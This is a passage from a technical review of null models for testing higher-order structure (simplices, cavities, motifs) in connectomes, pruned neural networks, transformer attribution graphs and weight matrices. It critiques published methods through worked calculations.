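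They also have no proof that the program can reach every allowed network. For networks without reciprocal connections, their argument depends on the conjecture that reversing connections one at a time can always remove all cycles without ever increasing the number of three-neuron cycles. They proved this for networks in which every pair of neurons is connected, and found no counterexample among 450 million sparser random networks. But the worm has 233 reciprocal connections and the rat circuit 15,258, and for such networks they offer only informal arguments. If the program does miss some networks, the z-scores compare the real network only with those the program can reach.

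### How often almost-complete simplices close

Random networks with the real simplex counts cannot show why those counts are so high. For that question, Unger, Krebs and Müller (2022), in *Simplex Closing Probabilities in Directed Graphs*, look at groups of neurons that are at most one connection short of a directed simplex. If A connects to both B and C, for example, the three neurons need only B→C or C→B. The closing probability p_d is the share of such almost-complete simplices in which the last connection exists:

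p_d = S_d · d(d + 1)/2 / A_d,

where S_d is the number of directed simplices of dimension d and A_d is the number of almost-complete ones, including those that the last connection completes. The factor d(d + 1)/2 appears because any connection in a complete simplex can play the part of the last one. In dimension 1 the closing probability is simply the density. In a density-matched graph it is the same in every dimension, because the last connection does not depend on the others.

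Unlike the ratio of simplex counts, this measure does not compound as the dimension rises. In the earlier example of seven separate groups of neurons, the measure is seven times the density in every dimension above 1, because every almost-complete simplex lies within a single group.

Unger and colleagues then estimate how much of each closing probability lower dimensions explain. A connection that completes a simplex of dimension 3 also completes two of dimension 2. Suppose the density is 5% and the closing probability in dimension 2 is 12%. Dimension 2 then contributes 7 percentage points, and the expected closing probability in dimension 3 is 5 + 2 × 7 = 19%. If the observed value is 25%, dimension 3 contributes the remaining 6 points. In general, the contribution c_d of dimension d is

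c_d = p_d − Σ C(d − 1, i − 1) · c_i,

where the sum runs over all lower dimensions i, and C(d − 1, i − 1) is the number of simplices of dimension i that the last connection completes at the same time.

This calculation assumes that simple rules should be credited before complicated ones and that their effects add up. Unger and colleagues present the first assumption as a heuristic. The second cannot hold in every dimension, because with the numbers above, dimensions 1 and 2 alone would predict a closing probability of 103% in dimension 15. A contribution can therefore be negative even if nothing in the wiring prevents larger simplices from forming, as with the seven separate groups, whose contribution in dimension 3 is −6 times the density.

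In the worm, most of the increase comes from dimension 2, but dimension 3 also contributes. A statistical model of mouse visual cortex shows why separating cell types can help. When Unger and colleagues analysed all its neurons together, dimension 3 made a clear contribution. Among excitatory neurons alone, dimensions 1 and 2 were enough to explain the closing probabilities. Among inhibitory neurons, there seemed to be an effect involving at least four neurons, which the researchers could not identify.

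They also analysed trained spiking networks, artificial networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. One network, with 128 units and 4,228 connections, was trained on labelled examples to detect anomalies in recordings from rodents' whisker stimulation. It had more simplices than a density-matched graph. In dimension 2, its closing probability was much higher than the density, but higher dimensions made no positive contribution.

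Unger and colleagues tested a possible cause by simulating spiking networks of 1,000 excitatory units with randomly placed connections. The networks used Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when its two units tend to fire together. The simulation also periodically removed weak connections and added new ones at random. If unit A drives both B and C, then B and C often fire together, so a new connection between them is likely to survive. The 100 trained networks had substantially more simplices than density-matched graphs, and again only dimension 2 made a positive contribution. Training can therefore produce an excess of simplices over a density-matched graph without any rule about groups of four or more units.

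The Hebbian explanation also predicts which groups of three units should become fully connected. Two units that share an input should often connect, and so should the ends of a chain A→B→C, but two units that only share a target should not. The simulated networks matched this prediction, and so did the 128-unit network, even though it was trained with backpropagation, which adjusts weights to reduce errors, rather than Hebbian learning.

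Unequal in-degrees could produce the same pattern. A unit with many inputs is more likely than others to share an input with another unit or to be the end of a chain, and it is also more likely to receive the connection that closes the trio. If out-degrees are equal, units that share a target are no more likely than others to receive that connection. Unger and colleagues compared the trios only with the level expected from density, so they did not separate the effects of learning rules from those of degrees.

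### Clustering beyond triangles

A related measure, for undirected networks, asks how often triangles grow into cliques of four. Yin, Benson and Leskovec (2018), in *Higher-order clustering in networks*, start with a triangle and a connection from one of its corners to a fourth neuron. The third-order clustering coefficient is the probability that the fourth neuron also connects to the other two corners. For a neuron with k partners that belongs to T triangles and Q cliques of four, it is

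C₃ = 3Q / ((k − 2) · T).

A neuron with five partners, four triangles and one clique of four has a coefficient of 3/(3 × 4) = 0.25.

For the worm, Yin and colleagues used the same undirected network as Shi and colleagues. Its average third-order coefficient was 0.14, compared with 0.04 in random networks with the same degrees. They then generated 100 stricter random networks that also matched the worm's ordinary clustering coefficient, calculated for each neuron and then averaged. These had a third-order coefficient of 0.17, which put the worm's coefficient more than five standard deviations below the null. Facebook friendships at Stanford and a map of internet connections both remained well above their stricter controls, so this null does not produce a shortage in every network.

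The worm's network nevertheless had twice as many cliques of four as the stricter random networks, 2,010 compared with 1,006 ± 74. Yin and colleagues explain that the clustering coefficient divides the number of cliques by the number of opportunities to form one. A network can therefore have many cliques of four and still have a low coefficient.

Matching the networks on average clustering may contribute to this contrast. The average gives every neuron equal weight, but a neuron with two partners needs only one triangle to reach a coefficient of 1, while a neuron with 20 partners needs 190. The random networks could therefore reach the worm's average clustering with fewer triangles than the worm has, and would then tend to have fewer cliques of four. The worm thus has more of these cliques than expected from its degrees and average clustering, but not necessarily more than expected from its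 number of triangles.

### Fixing the largest cliques

The simplicial configuration model fixes a different set of clique counts. *Construction of and efficient sampling from the simplicial configuration model* (Young, Petri and colleagues, 2017) applies it to simplicial complexes, which are shapes made of filled-in groups of nodes. Unlike flag complexes, they can leave some cliques unfilled. The model fixes only the sizes of the facets, which are the groups that no larger group contains, and the number of facets each node belongs to. An earlier version in *Generalized network structures* (2016) required all facets to have the same size.

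To sample from the model, Young and colleagues represent the complex as a two-sided network linking nodes to facets. At each step, their program rewires several links at random. If a node then appears twice in one facet, or one facet lies inside another, the program rejects the change and counts the unchanged complex as the step. Building each complex from scratch by matching nodes to facets at random would be much slower. In one of their test cases, every node belongs to four facets and every facet has eight nodes. Their formula implies that at most about one in 36,000 random matchings would avoid duplicate links, and some of those would still have one facet inside another.

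Three datasets were each compared with 1,000 random complexes. A network of insects and the plants they visit had Betti numbers typical of the null. A network of diseases and genes and another of crimes and the people involved both had significantly fewer one-dimensional cavities than expected. The crime data also had fewer separate pieces, probably because researchers collected them by following the ties of people already in the dataset.

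This model does not suit connectomes. In its random complexes, three facets of two neurons each, A–B, B–C and A–C, can surround an empty triangle. A flag complex would fill that triangle. Unger and Krebs point out that a connectome could therefore have fewer cavities than this null merely because its flag complex fills every clique. The model is better suited to data that record groups directly, such as sets of neurons that fire together.

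Newer samplers work with hypergraphs, in which a connection can join any number of nodes and a group can be connected without each of its subgroups having its own connection. Most of these samplers rewire an existing hypergraph step by step, because drawing one uniformly from scratch is difficult, according to *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily*. *Hypercurveball algorithm for sampling hypergraphs with fixed degrees* (2024) adapts a method that trades many links at once instead of swapping two at a time. *Uniformly sampling random directed hypergraphs with fixed degrees* (Kraakman and Stegehuis, 2026) extends uniform sampling to directed hypergraphs, though its result for one class of them is only partial.

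Fixing degrees in a hypergraph does not fix the clique counts of a connectome, because changing one connection between two neurons can create or destroy many cliques. For the same reason, Unger and Krebs could not simply adapt the simplicial configuration model. They planned to combine their program with one that rewires undirected connections while preserving clique counts. With such a control, researchers could test the pattern of connected pairs as well as the directions of the connections.

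## Baselines for layered networks

Unger and Krebs suspected that the rat circuit has few cavities because most of its connections run from lower to higher layers. In an artificial layered network, every connection runs that way by design. The architecture therefore determines many clique, cavity and motif counts before training begins, and a control that ignores the layers will make those counts look like discoveries.

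### Loops without skip connections

Without skip connections, no clique has more than two units, because three layers cannot all be adjacent to one another. With no triangles to fill the loops, every independent loop is a cavity:

β₁ = connections − units + connected pieces.

There are no cavities of higher dimension.

A fully connected network with layers of 10, 8 and 4 units has 10 × 8 + 8 × 4 = 112 connections and 22 units, so β₁ = 112 − 22 + 1 = 91. Training changes the weights but not this number. Any rewiring that keeps the network connected and free of triangles also gives 91. An undirected random graph with the same size and density would have about 175 triangles. The layered network has none, but only because its architecture doesn't allow them.

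Pruning, which deletes connections, lets the number of cavities vary only slightly more. If 60 of the 112 connections remain and the network is still in one piece, it has 60 − 22 + 1 = 39 cavities, regardless of which 60 remain. If the 60 connections leave five units unconnected and join the rest into one piece, the network has six pieces and 44 cavities, and the five extra cavities are due only to the unused units.

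The same applies when researchers add connections from the strongest weight to the weakest and count cavities at each step. After k connections, the number of cavities in the 22-unit network is k − 22 plus the number of connected pieces. The curve of one-dimensional cavities therefore adds no information to the curve of connected pieces.

### Skip connections

Skip connections let a unit send its output past the next layer. If every unit connects to every unit in all later layers, any choice of one unit per layer is a directed simplex, because each chosen unit connects to all the later ones. A network with twelve layers of two units has 2¹² = 4,096 simplices of dimension 11. A density-matched random graph with the same 24 units and 264 connections would have about 0.0000009 on average. The layered network has over 4 billion times as many, even without training.

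Skip connections also change the cavities. In the network with layers of 10, 8 and 4 units, adding all 40 connections from the first layer to the third creates 320 triangles. These triangles fill all 91 loops but also enclose 189 two-dimensional cavities. A network with only some of these skip connections can fall between these two cases, so its cavity counts can depend on which connections remain after training or pruning.

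Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are close to the fully skip-connected case. Each component adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, which all later components read. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the components that move information between words. If every head connects to every head in later layers, the network has 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, directed simplices of dimension 11.

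A more useful question is which possible connections are strong. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair in which the second component can read what the first has written. If W is the matrix through which one component writes and R the matrix through which the other reads, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the reader is most sensitive to the directions in which the writer mainly writes. The null model rotates one component's directions at random and leaves everything else about the two matrices unchanged. If the stream has d dimensions, the mean of C² is then exactly 1/d, or about 0.0013 for GPT-2 small.

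This control never creates a backward connection, so its results cannot be an artifact of the order of the layers. But between 70% and 89% of head pairs differ clearly from chance, some aligned more closely than random directions and others less, so the test does little to single out the important pairs. It also covers only one pair at a time, so a researcher would still need random networks that preserve the order of the layers to find out whether strong connections form more triangles than expected.

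### Path homology

The directed flag complex finds only loops in a layered network because it can fill a shape only where shortcuts exist. Path homology also counts cavities, but it uses directed paths and does not require shortcuts. The path A→B→C has a missing side because A does not connect directly to C. If a second path A→D→C exists, it has the same missing side, so subtracting one path from the other cancels that side. Together, the two paths fill the loop made by their four connections, which the directed flag complex leaves open.

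Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues (2019), in *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks*, prove exactly how many cavities this gives in a fully connected network without skip connections. If the L layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, the number of cavities of dimension L − 1 is

(n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1) … (n_L − 1),

and there are none in any other dimension. (The theorem uses reduced homology, which doesn't count a single connected piece as a feature of dimension 0.) Layers of 10, 8 and 4 units give 9 × 7 × 3 = 189 two-dimensional cavities. This is the same number as in the directed flag complex after adding all skip connections, although here the network has none. A network with a single output unit has no cavities at all under path homology, because one factor is zero.

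Chowdhury and colleagues also prove the loop formula for the directed flag complex. Their example is a network with layers of 4, 10 and 3 units, trained to classify iris flowers. Both formulas happen to give 54 cavities, but these are two-dimensional in path homology and one-dimensional in the directed flag complex.

They trained this network from ten sets of random initial weights and then removed connections, starting with the weakest. The number of two-dimensional cavities fell gradually from 54, while one-dimensional cavities became more common for a time. Some decline is inevitable because a network with no connections has no cavities. The example includes only trained networks, so it cannot show whether removing connections at random would produce a similar curve.

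### Motifs in pruned flight-control networks

Cliques are impossible without skip connections, but a pruned network can still contain many other small patterns. Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, counted occurrences of eight such patterns in 350 networks trained to control a simulated hawkmoth. Each network received ten variables describing the moth's initial and desired final states, and its seven outputs included the forces and torque needed to move from one to the other. The hidden layers had 400, 400, 400 and 16 units.

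After training the networks on 10 million simulated flights, the researchers repeatedly removed the weakest weights and retrained the networks. They also removed connections from units that no longer received any input. At 98% sparsity, about 6,600 of the original 330,512 connections remained. For each network, they generated 1,000 random networks with the same layers and the same number of connections between each pair of adjacent layers.

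All eight motifs had average z-scores beyond about ±10. The two chain motifs were rarer than in the random networks, and the other six were more common. The z-scores were near zero before much pruning, because the connections in a nearly full layer can be arranged in few ways, and moved away from zero as more connections were removed. Zahn and colleagues concluded that networks with different initial weights converge on similar wiring when forced to be sparse.

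The random networks did not preserve each unit's degree. Adjacent layers form a bipartite network, so the fan identity applies. In the table, "in" and "out" are a unit's in-degree and out-degree, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Motif | How to count it | Do degrees fix the count? | Result at 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging, with two or three sources | Sum of C(in, 2) or C(in, 3) over units | Yes | More common |
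| Diverging, with two or three targets | Sum of C(out, 2) or C(out, 3) over units | Yes | More common |
| Two-step chain | Sum of in × out over hidden units | Yes | Rarer |
| Three-step chain | Sum of in(u) × out(v) over middle connections u→v | No | Rarer |
| Bi-fan | Sum of C(shared targets, 2) over pairs of units in a layer | No | More common |
| Bi-parallel | Sum of C(two-step routes, 2) over pairs of units two layers apart | No | More common |

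The degrees of the units fully determine the counts of five of the eight motifs. The counts of converging and diverging patterns, or fans, depend on how unequal the degrees are. If a layer has n units with mean degree k and variance s², the number of two-connection fans is n(k² − k + s²)/2. The random networks keep n and k, so any difference in this number comes from s². Pruning by weight can easily leave some units with many connections and others with few, which produces an excess of fans.

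The shortage of two-step chains reflects how in-degree and out-degree are paired in each hidden unit. Suppose one hidden unit has four inputs and one output, and another has one input and four outputs. They form 4 + 4 = 8 chains. If one unit instead had four inputs and four outputs, and the other had one of each, they would form 16 + 1 = 17. Random placement gives 12.5 on average. In the flight networks, units with many inputs must therefore tend to have few outputs. This may be an interesting result of pruning, but it concerns individual units rather than arrangements of three units.

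Two of the published counts also conflict with the formulas in the table. For one network, Zahn and colleagues report 64,249 converging patterns with two sources and 64,182 with three. At most 1,223 units can receive connections. If the 64,249 pairs of inputs were spread evenly over all of them, each unit would have about 10.8 inputs, and there would be at least 187,000 trios. An uneven spread would give more trios. The program may have counted pairs in both cases but skipped units with fewer than three inputs the second time. The difference of 67 would then be the number of units with exactly two inputs.

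The remaining three motifs can vary when degrees are fixed, so they could reveal more about the wiring:

- Three-step chains would show whether units with many inputs connect to units with many outputs. Suppose two units have three inputs and one input, and they connect to two units with three outputs and one output. Pairing large with large gives 9 + 1 = 10 chains, while pairing large with small gives 3 + 3 = 6.
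- An excess of bi-fans would mean that units in the same layer share more targets than their degrees imply, perhaps because they carry related information.
- An excess of bi-parallels would mean that signals often split between two units and meet again two layers later.

The published z-scores cannot settle any of these questions, because unequal degrees also affect the counts of all three motifs. In a sparse pair of layers, the expected number of bi-fans grows as the square of the number of converging pairs times the square of the number of diverging pairs. If unequal degrees double both pair counts, it rises about sixteenfold, even if the wiring is otherwise random.

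The similarity among the 350 networks is also hard to attribute to the flight task, because the networks shared their architecture, training data and pruning schedule, and the study included no second task for comparison. Zahn and colleagues suggest comparing networks pruned by weight with randomly pruned ones, which would help isolate the effects of the pruning method.

### Random networks that respect the order

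Ordinary double edge swaps preserve degrees but not layer structure. For example, swapping the targets of a connection from layer 1 to layer 2 and a connection from layer 2 to layer 3 creates a skip connection from layer 1 to layer 3 and a connection within layer 2. If the network already has skip connections, swaps can also create backward connections, reciprocal pairs and cycles.

Carstens (2013) found in *Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks* that randomising a network without preserving the order of its nodes can produce false results. When the real network has no cycles but its randomised versions do, patterns that contain cycles appear significantly rare. In the three real networks Carstens examined, however, the same patterns were over-represented under every control. Ignoring the order therefore makes reported shortages of cycles meaningless, but it does not invalidate every reported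 excess.

A control could simply exclude cycles, but Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, argue that it should preserve the order that rules them out. Their examples of such networks include feedforward neural networks. Their method, adapted to layers, works like this:

1. Give every unit as many incoming and outgoing stubs as it has connections.
2. Start with the second layer. Join each of its incoming stubs to an unused outgoing stub, chosen at random from all earlier layers.
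3. Do the same for each later layer until no stubs remain.

The number of choices at each step depends only on the degrees, so every matching of stubs is equally likely. Matching stubs this way is fast, but it can connect the same two units more than once. It also doesn't preserve the number of connections between each pair of layers, so it may replace many short connections with long ones.

A modified double edge swap avoids both problems. The program chooses two connections, A→B and C→D, and exchanges their targets only if A and C are in the same layer or B and D are. Either condition keeps every connection pointing forward and leaves the number of connections between each pair of layers unchanged. The program rejects swaps that would create duplicate connections and, as usual, counts each rejected attempt as a step. Without skip connections, each pair of adjacent layers can be randomised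 separately, and swaps can reach every arrangement with the same degrees. With skip connections, the program may not reach every allowed network, so researchers should at least check that different starting points give the same null mean.

### Attribution graphs of language models

An attribution graph shows which parts of a language model influenced one another while it processed a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, builds these graphs from a replacement model. In this model, a transcoder, a network trained to imitate some of the original model's layers, represents their computation through features that are easier to interpret than the original units. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens (words or word fragments), the active features and the possible outputs. Each connection has a weight that measures influence, and *Circuit Tracing in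 Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes removing connections with negligible weights.

Michael J. Kenney's blog post *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* analysed motifs in 99 of these graphs, which came from the website Neuronpedia and had between 24 and 433 nodes. Kenney compared each graph with 1,000 randomised versions. Feedforward loops were more common in every graph than in its randomised versions (mean z-score 25.7), and two-step chains without a shortcut were more common in 97% of graphs (mean z-score 19.8). Five patterns with reciprocal connections had mean z-scores between −15 and −17, and cycles of three nodes were significantly rare in 98% of graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists the accompanying software among community projects for Neuronpedia.

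Kenney's results show that the randomised graphs cannot have both preserved degrees and allowed only connections from earlier to later layers, although Kenney reports that they did. A network with only forward connections has no reciprocal pairs or cycles, so the z-scores for those patterns would be undefined, as they are for fans when the degrees are fixed. Negative z-scores are possible only if some randomised graphs contained backward connections.

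The chains provide a separate check. In a network with only forward connections, every two-step path A→B→C either has the shortcut A→C, which makes it a feedforward loop, or does not. Therefore

chains without a shortcut + feedforward loops = Σ in × out.

With the degrees fixed, the two z-scores must be exact opposites, as they are for triangles and open paths. Kenney's are both strongly positive.

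One graph from the post, for a prompt asking how to make a bomb, shows the effect of ignoring the order. A density-matched graph with the same 69 nodes and 876 connections would have about 82 reciprocal pairs and 680 three-node cycles, while the real graph cannot have any. If every connection had to follow a fixed order of the nodes, the expected number of feedforward loops would rise from about 2,050 to 2,730. Some of the reported excess of feedforward loops may therefore come from the direction of computation alone. It is unknown how much of the excess would remain under a control that kept both degrees and order.

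Such a control would also make most of the three-node census redundant, because the degrees and the number of feedforward loops together determine every other three-node count. For example, the number of diverging pairs whose two targets do not connect equals Σ C(out, 2) minus the number of feedforward loops, and the number of converging pairs whose two sources do not connect equals Σ C(in, 2) minus the number of feedforward loops. Kenney found similar motif profiles across nine categories of prompts, but under the proper control any two normalised profiles would be either identical or exact opposites. Counts of bi-fans, bi-parallels and directed simplices of four or more nodes would provide more information.

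A fair baseline for attribution graphs also has to preserve token position. In these language models, information can flow from an earlier token to a later one but not back. Features at the same position may also connect more often, much as nearby neurons do, and this could create triangles. The modified swap can account for both if A and C, or B and D, must share a token position as well as a layer. This preserves:

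- the order of layers and tokens
- the number of connections between each pair of layer-and-position groups
- every node's in-degree and out-degree

It also ensures that every feature still leads to an output. If only output nodes lack outgoing connections, any path that keeps moving forward must end at one of them.

The baseline needs a fairly large graph to work well. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports 40 to 80 features for the language model Gemma-2-2B with heavy pruning and about 585 with lighter pruning. When a few dozen features are spread over many layers and tokens, most groups contain only one or two, and few swaps are possible. Researchers could then preserve broader groups, such as neighbouring layers, and report what this no longer preserves.

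Other studies compare attribution graphs from correct and incorrect answers instead of using random networks. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined answers that a language model gave using retrieved documents. They compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones for each of three sets of questions. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, fewer groups of three nodes with no connections among them, and more groups in which two nodes both connect to a third.

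They were also denser, which could explain some of the other differences. If 10% of node pairs connect at random, 72.9% of three-node groups have no connections. At 12%, the share falls to 68.1%. Guo and colleagues therefore show that the graphs differ, but not that the difference lies in the arrangement of connections. They could test this by randomising each graph while keeping its order and degrees fixed, then comparing the z-scores of correct and incorrect answers.

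The distinction may not matter for detecting errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise incorrect reasoning steps from properties of their attribution graphs. On arithmetic problems, it ranked a random incorrect step above a random correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. The classifier used density, the number of active features, their distribution across layers, and more complex measures of connectivity. Any of these can help predict an error, even those that a null model would hold fixed. Showing that higher-order structure contributes would require comparing the full classifier with one that uses only the simpler properties.

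## Shuffling weights or activations

Pruned networks and attribution graphs lack some of the possible connections, so a control can rearrange the ones they have. In most artificial networks, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, so edge swapping has nothing to exchange. A fully connected layer with 100 sending and 100 receiving units has the same 10,000 connections before and after training. Any structure that training adds must therefore lie in the weights, especially in the positions of the large ones. A suitable control shuffles the weights among the existing connections.

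### Thresholds and filtrations

To find motifs or cavities in a full layer, researchers first have to decide which connections count as strong. They can ignore the signs of the weights and apply either a single threshold or a filtration, which goes through every threshold in turn. In their 2016 review, Giusti and colleagues show a modular network and a uniform one that look alike at certain thresholds but break into separate pieces in quite different ways as the threshold changes.

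A filtration depends only on the order of the weights, so squaring them all would not change it. Shuffling the weights makes this order random, so the 500 strongest weights form a random layered graph with 500 connections, and likewise for any other number. A weight shuffle is therefore equivalent to the density-matched random graph at every density, restricted to the connections the layer allows.

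### What a shuffle within a layer keeps

Weight shuffling takes all the weights in a layer and deals them out again at random. The layer keeps its mean weight, its variance, its largest weight and the number of weights above any threshold. It loses each unit's total weight, and with it any rows or columns of large weights. (A row of the weight matrix holds the weights one unit receives, and a column holds those one unit sends.)

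Suppose 50 of the 100 receiving units each have nine of the 500 strongest weights, and the other 50 each have one. These weights form 50 × 36 = 1,800 converging pairs, compared with an average of 1,235 in shuffled layers. The excess shows only that some units have more strong inputs than others. Unequal degrees cause the same problem in a density-matched graph.

Some of this unevenness may not affect what the network computes. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive values unchanged and output zero otherwise. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. But the layer now has a row of large weights, which would look like structure when compared with shuffled weights. Rescaling every unit this way before the test, so that all have incoming weights of the same overall size, would remove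 the ambiguity.

Shuffling weights across the whole network is a looser control than shuffling them within each layer. Layers often differ in the typical size of their weights, sometimes only because of how they were initialised. Mixing the layers also removes these differences, so their effects can be mistaken for higher-order connectivity.

### Keeping each unit's total weight

Brain researchers call the total weight of a node's connections its strength. Ansmann and Lehnertz (2012), in *Constrained randomisation of weighted networks*, generate networks that are random apart from their strengths, and compare them with networks that keep the original weights instead. In a fully connected layer, a simple way to preserve the totals is to pick two sending units, A and B, and two receiving units, C and D, then add a small amount to the weights A→C and B→D and subtract it from A→D and B→C. All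 four units keep their totals, but the individual weights change, so after many such moves the layer has a different set of weights.

Keeping both the weights and each node's total weight, or strength, is harder, because swapping two weights usually changes some strengths. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2011) describes an approximate method. After rewiring the connections, the algorithm ranks them by expected weight, based on how much more weight each node needs to reach its original strength. It picks a connection at random, gives it the original weight of the same rank, and then ranks the remaining connections again. In networks of at least 100 nodes, the resulting strengths correlated above 0.9 with the original ones.

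The simulated-annealing method of Milisav and colleagues comes much closer:

1. Rewire the network with double edge swaps, so that each connection carries its weight along.
2. Choose two connections at random and consider exchanging their weights.
3. Accept the exchange if it brings the nodes' strengths closer to the original ones, as measured by the mean squared error.
4. If it makes the error larger, accept it with a probability that depends on a "temperature". A high temperature makes such exchanges common, which keeps the program from getting stuck too early.
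5. Lower the temperature gradually and repeat.

In four brain networks, the rank correlation between original and randomised strengths averaged at least 0.996. The method performed worse on networks with very few connections or a few extremely large weights. *A spectrum of routing strategies for brain networks* had already used a similar annealing procedure, with 500 random networks per subject.

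The stricter control can make a pattern easier to detect. Milisav and colleagues tested for a weighted rich club, a group of highly connected regions with unusually strong connections to one another. In one of their two datasets, the rich club was significant only when compared with the annealed networks. Ordinary rewiring gave the best-connected regions too much total weight, which made the expected connections between them too strong.

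A fully connected layer does not need the rewiring step. The version for directed networks tracks incoming and outgoing totals separately, as a weight matrix requires. But equal totals do not guarantee equal numbers of strong connections, because one weight of 9 gives the same total as nine weights of 1. A researcher who counts motifs at a single threshold can hold those numbers constant directly by applying edge swaps to the connections that remain after thresholding.

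### Separating wiring from weight placement

Rewiring a sparse weighted network changes both which nodes connect and which connection has which weight. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) separate these two changes in reservoir computing, where a recurrent network stays fixed and training adjusts only a linear readout of its activity. Earlier studies used human connectomes as the fixed network and compared their performance with that of rewired versions.

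Let s be the connectome's score, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewired networks' scores. The extra ingredient is s̄, the connectome's average score after its weights have been redistributed on its own wiring, by the same rule that the null model uses. Then

(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ.

The left side is the usual z-score. The first term on the right measures the effect of the wiring, and the second measures the effect of how the weights are assigned to connections. In a fully connected layer, the first term is always zero because only one wiring is possible.

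In 200 adult connectomes, the average z-score against degree-preserving rewiring was 0.98. Wiring contributed 0.70 of that, and weight placement contributed the rest, or 28%. Against annealed networks, the share from weight placement was 56%. On a memory test with five adult connectomes, the apparent deficit relative to rewired networks (z = −2.76) came from weight placement, since the wiring term was +0.30.

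Bertamini and colleagues attribute much of this effect to a routine step before the test, in which they rescale every network so that the largest eigenvalue of its weight matrix has a set value. Putting large weights between hubs raises that eigenvalue, and the rescaling then weakens all the other connections. The shares therefore depend on how strongly a researcher scales the network, and ranged from 5% to 33% for ordinary rewiring. A single redistribution of the weights is also too noisy, with an error of about one z-unit, so they average at least 25 redistributions.

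### Neural persistence

In 2019, Rieck and colleagues introduced neural persistence, a topological summary of a trained network's weights. They proposed using it to decide when to stop training if no validation data are available. In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023), Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues shuffled weights to find out what neural persistence measures.

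The calculation divides the size of every weight by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. It then adds the connections of one layer from strongest to weakest and records a weight w whenever the new connection joins two separate pieces. With n sending and m receiving units there are n + m pieces at the start, so it records n + m − 1 weights. In the version that Girrbach and colleagues use, the layer's neural persistence is

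√(1 + Σ(1 − w)²) / √(n + m − 1),

where the sum runs over the recorded weights. The value for the whole network is the average over its layers.

For example, a layer might have three sending and three receiving units, with four weights of 1 and five of 0.1. If the four large weights join the same two senders to the same two receivers, the last of them closes a loop and is not recorded. The recorded weights are then 1, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the measure is 0.72. In every other arrangement, all four large weights are recorded and the measure is 0.60. Of the 126 possible arrangements, 9 form such a block, so the mean under shuffling is 0.61 and the block has a p-value of 1/14.

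Concentrating large weights on a few units therefore raises neural persistence. Making most weights small compared with the largest one in the network also raises it, regardless of where those weights are. Girrbach and colleagues proved bounds that reflect both influences, then measured them in networks trained on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST), and clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

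They began with linear classifiers, which have a single layer of weights. Shuffling changed neural persistence substantially, so these networks had rows or columns of large weights, which is unsurprising for images because some pixels are much more informative than others. Within each dataset, the logarithm of the weight variance explained about 99% of the remaining differences between networks.

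The deep networks had two to four layers of weights and hidden layers of 50 to 650 units. For each combination of settings and each layer, the researchers compared neural persistence before and after shuffling the weights. The difference was significant in 60 of 72 comparisons in the first layer, which reads the pixels, and in none of 144 in later layers. Most changes in the later layers were below 0.02, about as large as the differences between networks with different initial weights. In these layers, neural persistence was therefore roughly a measure of weight variance.

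However, the test was not very sensitive because it treated original and shuffled values as unrelated samples, even though each shuffled matrix contains exactly the weights of its original. If the samples had been unrelated, a few of the 144 comparisons should have been significant by chance. Comparing each matrix only with its own shuffled copies could reveal smaller differences. The small size of the changes is stronger evidence than the p-values.

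Girrbach and colleagues also tried using the variance alone to decide when to stop training. Training lasted two epochs (passes through the data) longer on average than with neural persistence, and accuracy was slightly higher. Neural persistence, a topological measure, therefore offered no advantage over the variance, though it takes more computation.

They proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which standardises the weights in each layer and treats the network as a whole. For each pair of input and output units, it finds the path whose weakest connection is strongest, and it summarises the strengths of these weakest connections in the same way as before. The new measure did not follow the variance and was better suited to detecting corrupted images than an earlier method based on neural persistence. It was no more useful for deciding when to stop training.

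The networks were small image classifiers, and the shuffle tested only the kind of structure that neural persistence measures. Shuffling the weights of a later layer would leave neural persistence almost unchanged but would normally ruin the network's accuracy, because the placement of weights can matter a great deal even when the large ones are not concentrated in particular rows or columns.

### Shuffled pruning masks

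Measuring a network's accuracy after shuffling its pruning mask directly tests whether the exact placement of connections matters. The mask lists which connections remain, and shuffling it within each layer moves them at random. The shuffle preserves the fraction removed from each layer, such as 20% of the first and 30% of the second in an example from *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021). The earlier study of flight-control networks used random networks of this kind to test for motifs.

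Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, examined four ways to choose a pruning mask before training. One keeps the largest initial weights. The other three, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, use more elaborate scores meant to identify important connections. The researchers shuffled each mask within each layer, then trained the network as usual. In image classifiers of several sizes, accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had found good proportions of connections to keep in each layer, but their choice of individual connections did not improve accuracy.

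Shuffling helped SynFlow at very high sparsity because SynFlow's masks tend to cut off whole units. In VGG-16, its mask removed 52% of the units, and shuffling reduced this to 0%. SynFlow's original masks would probably have very different motif counts from a random layered graph, but here that difference was a defect in the masks.

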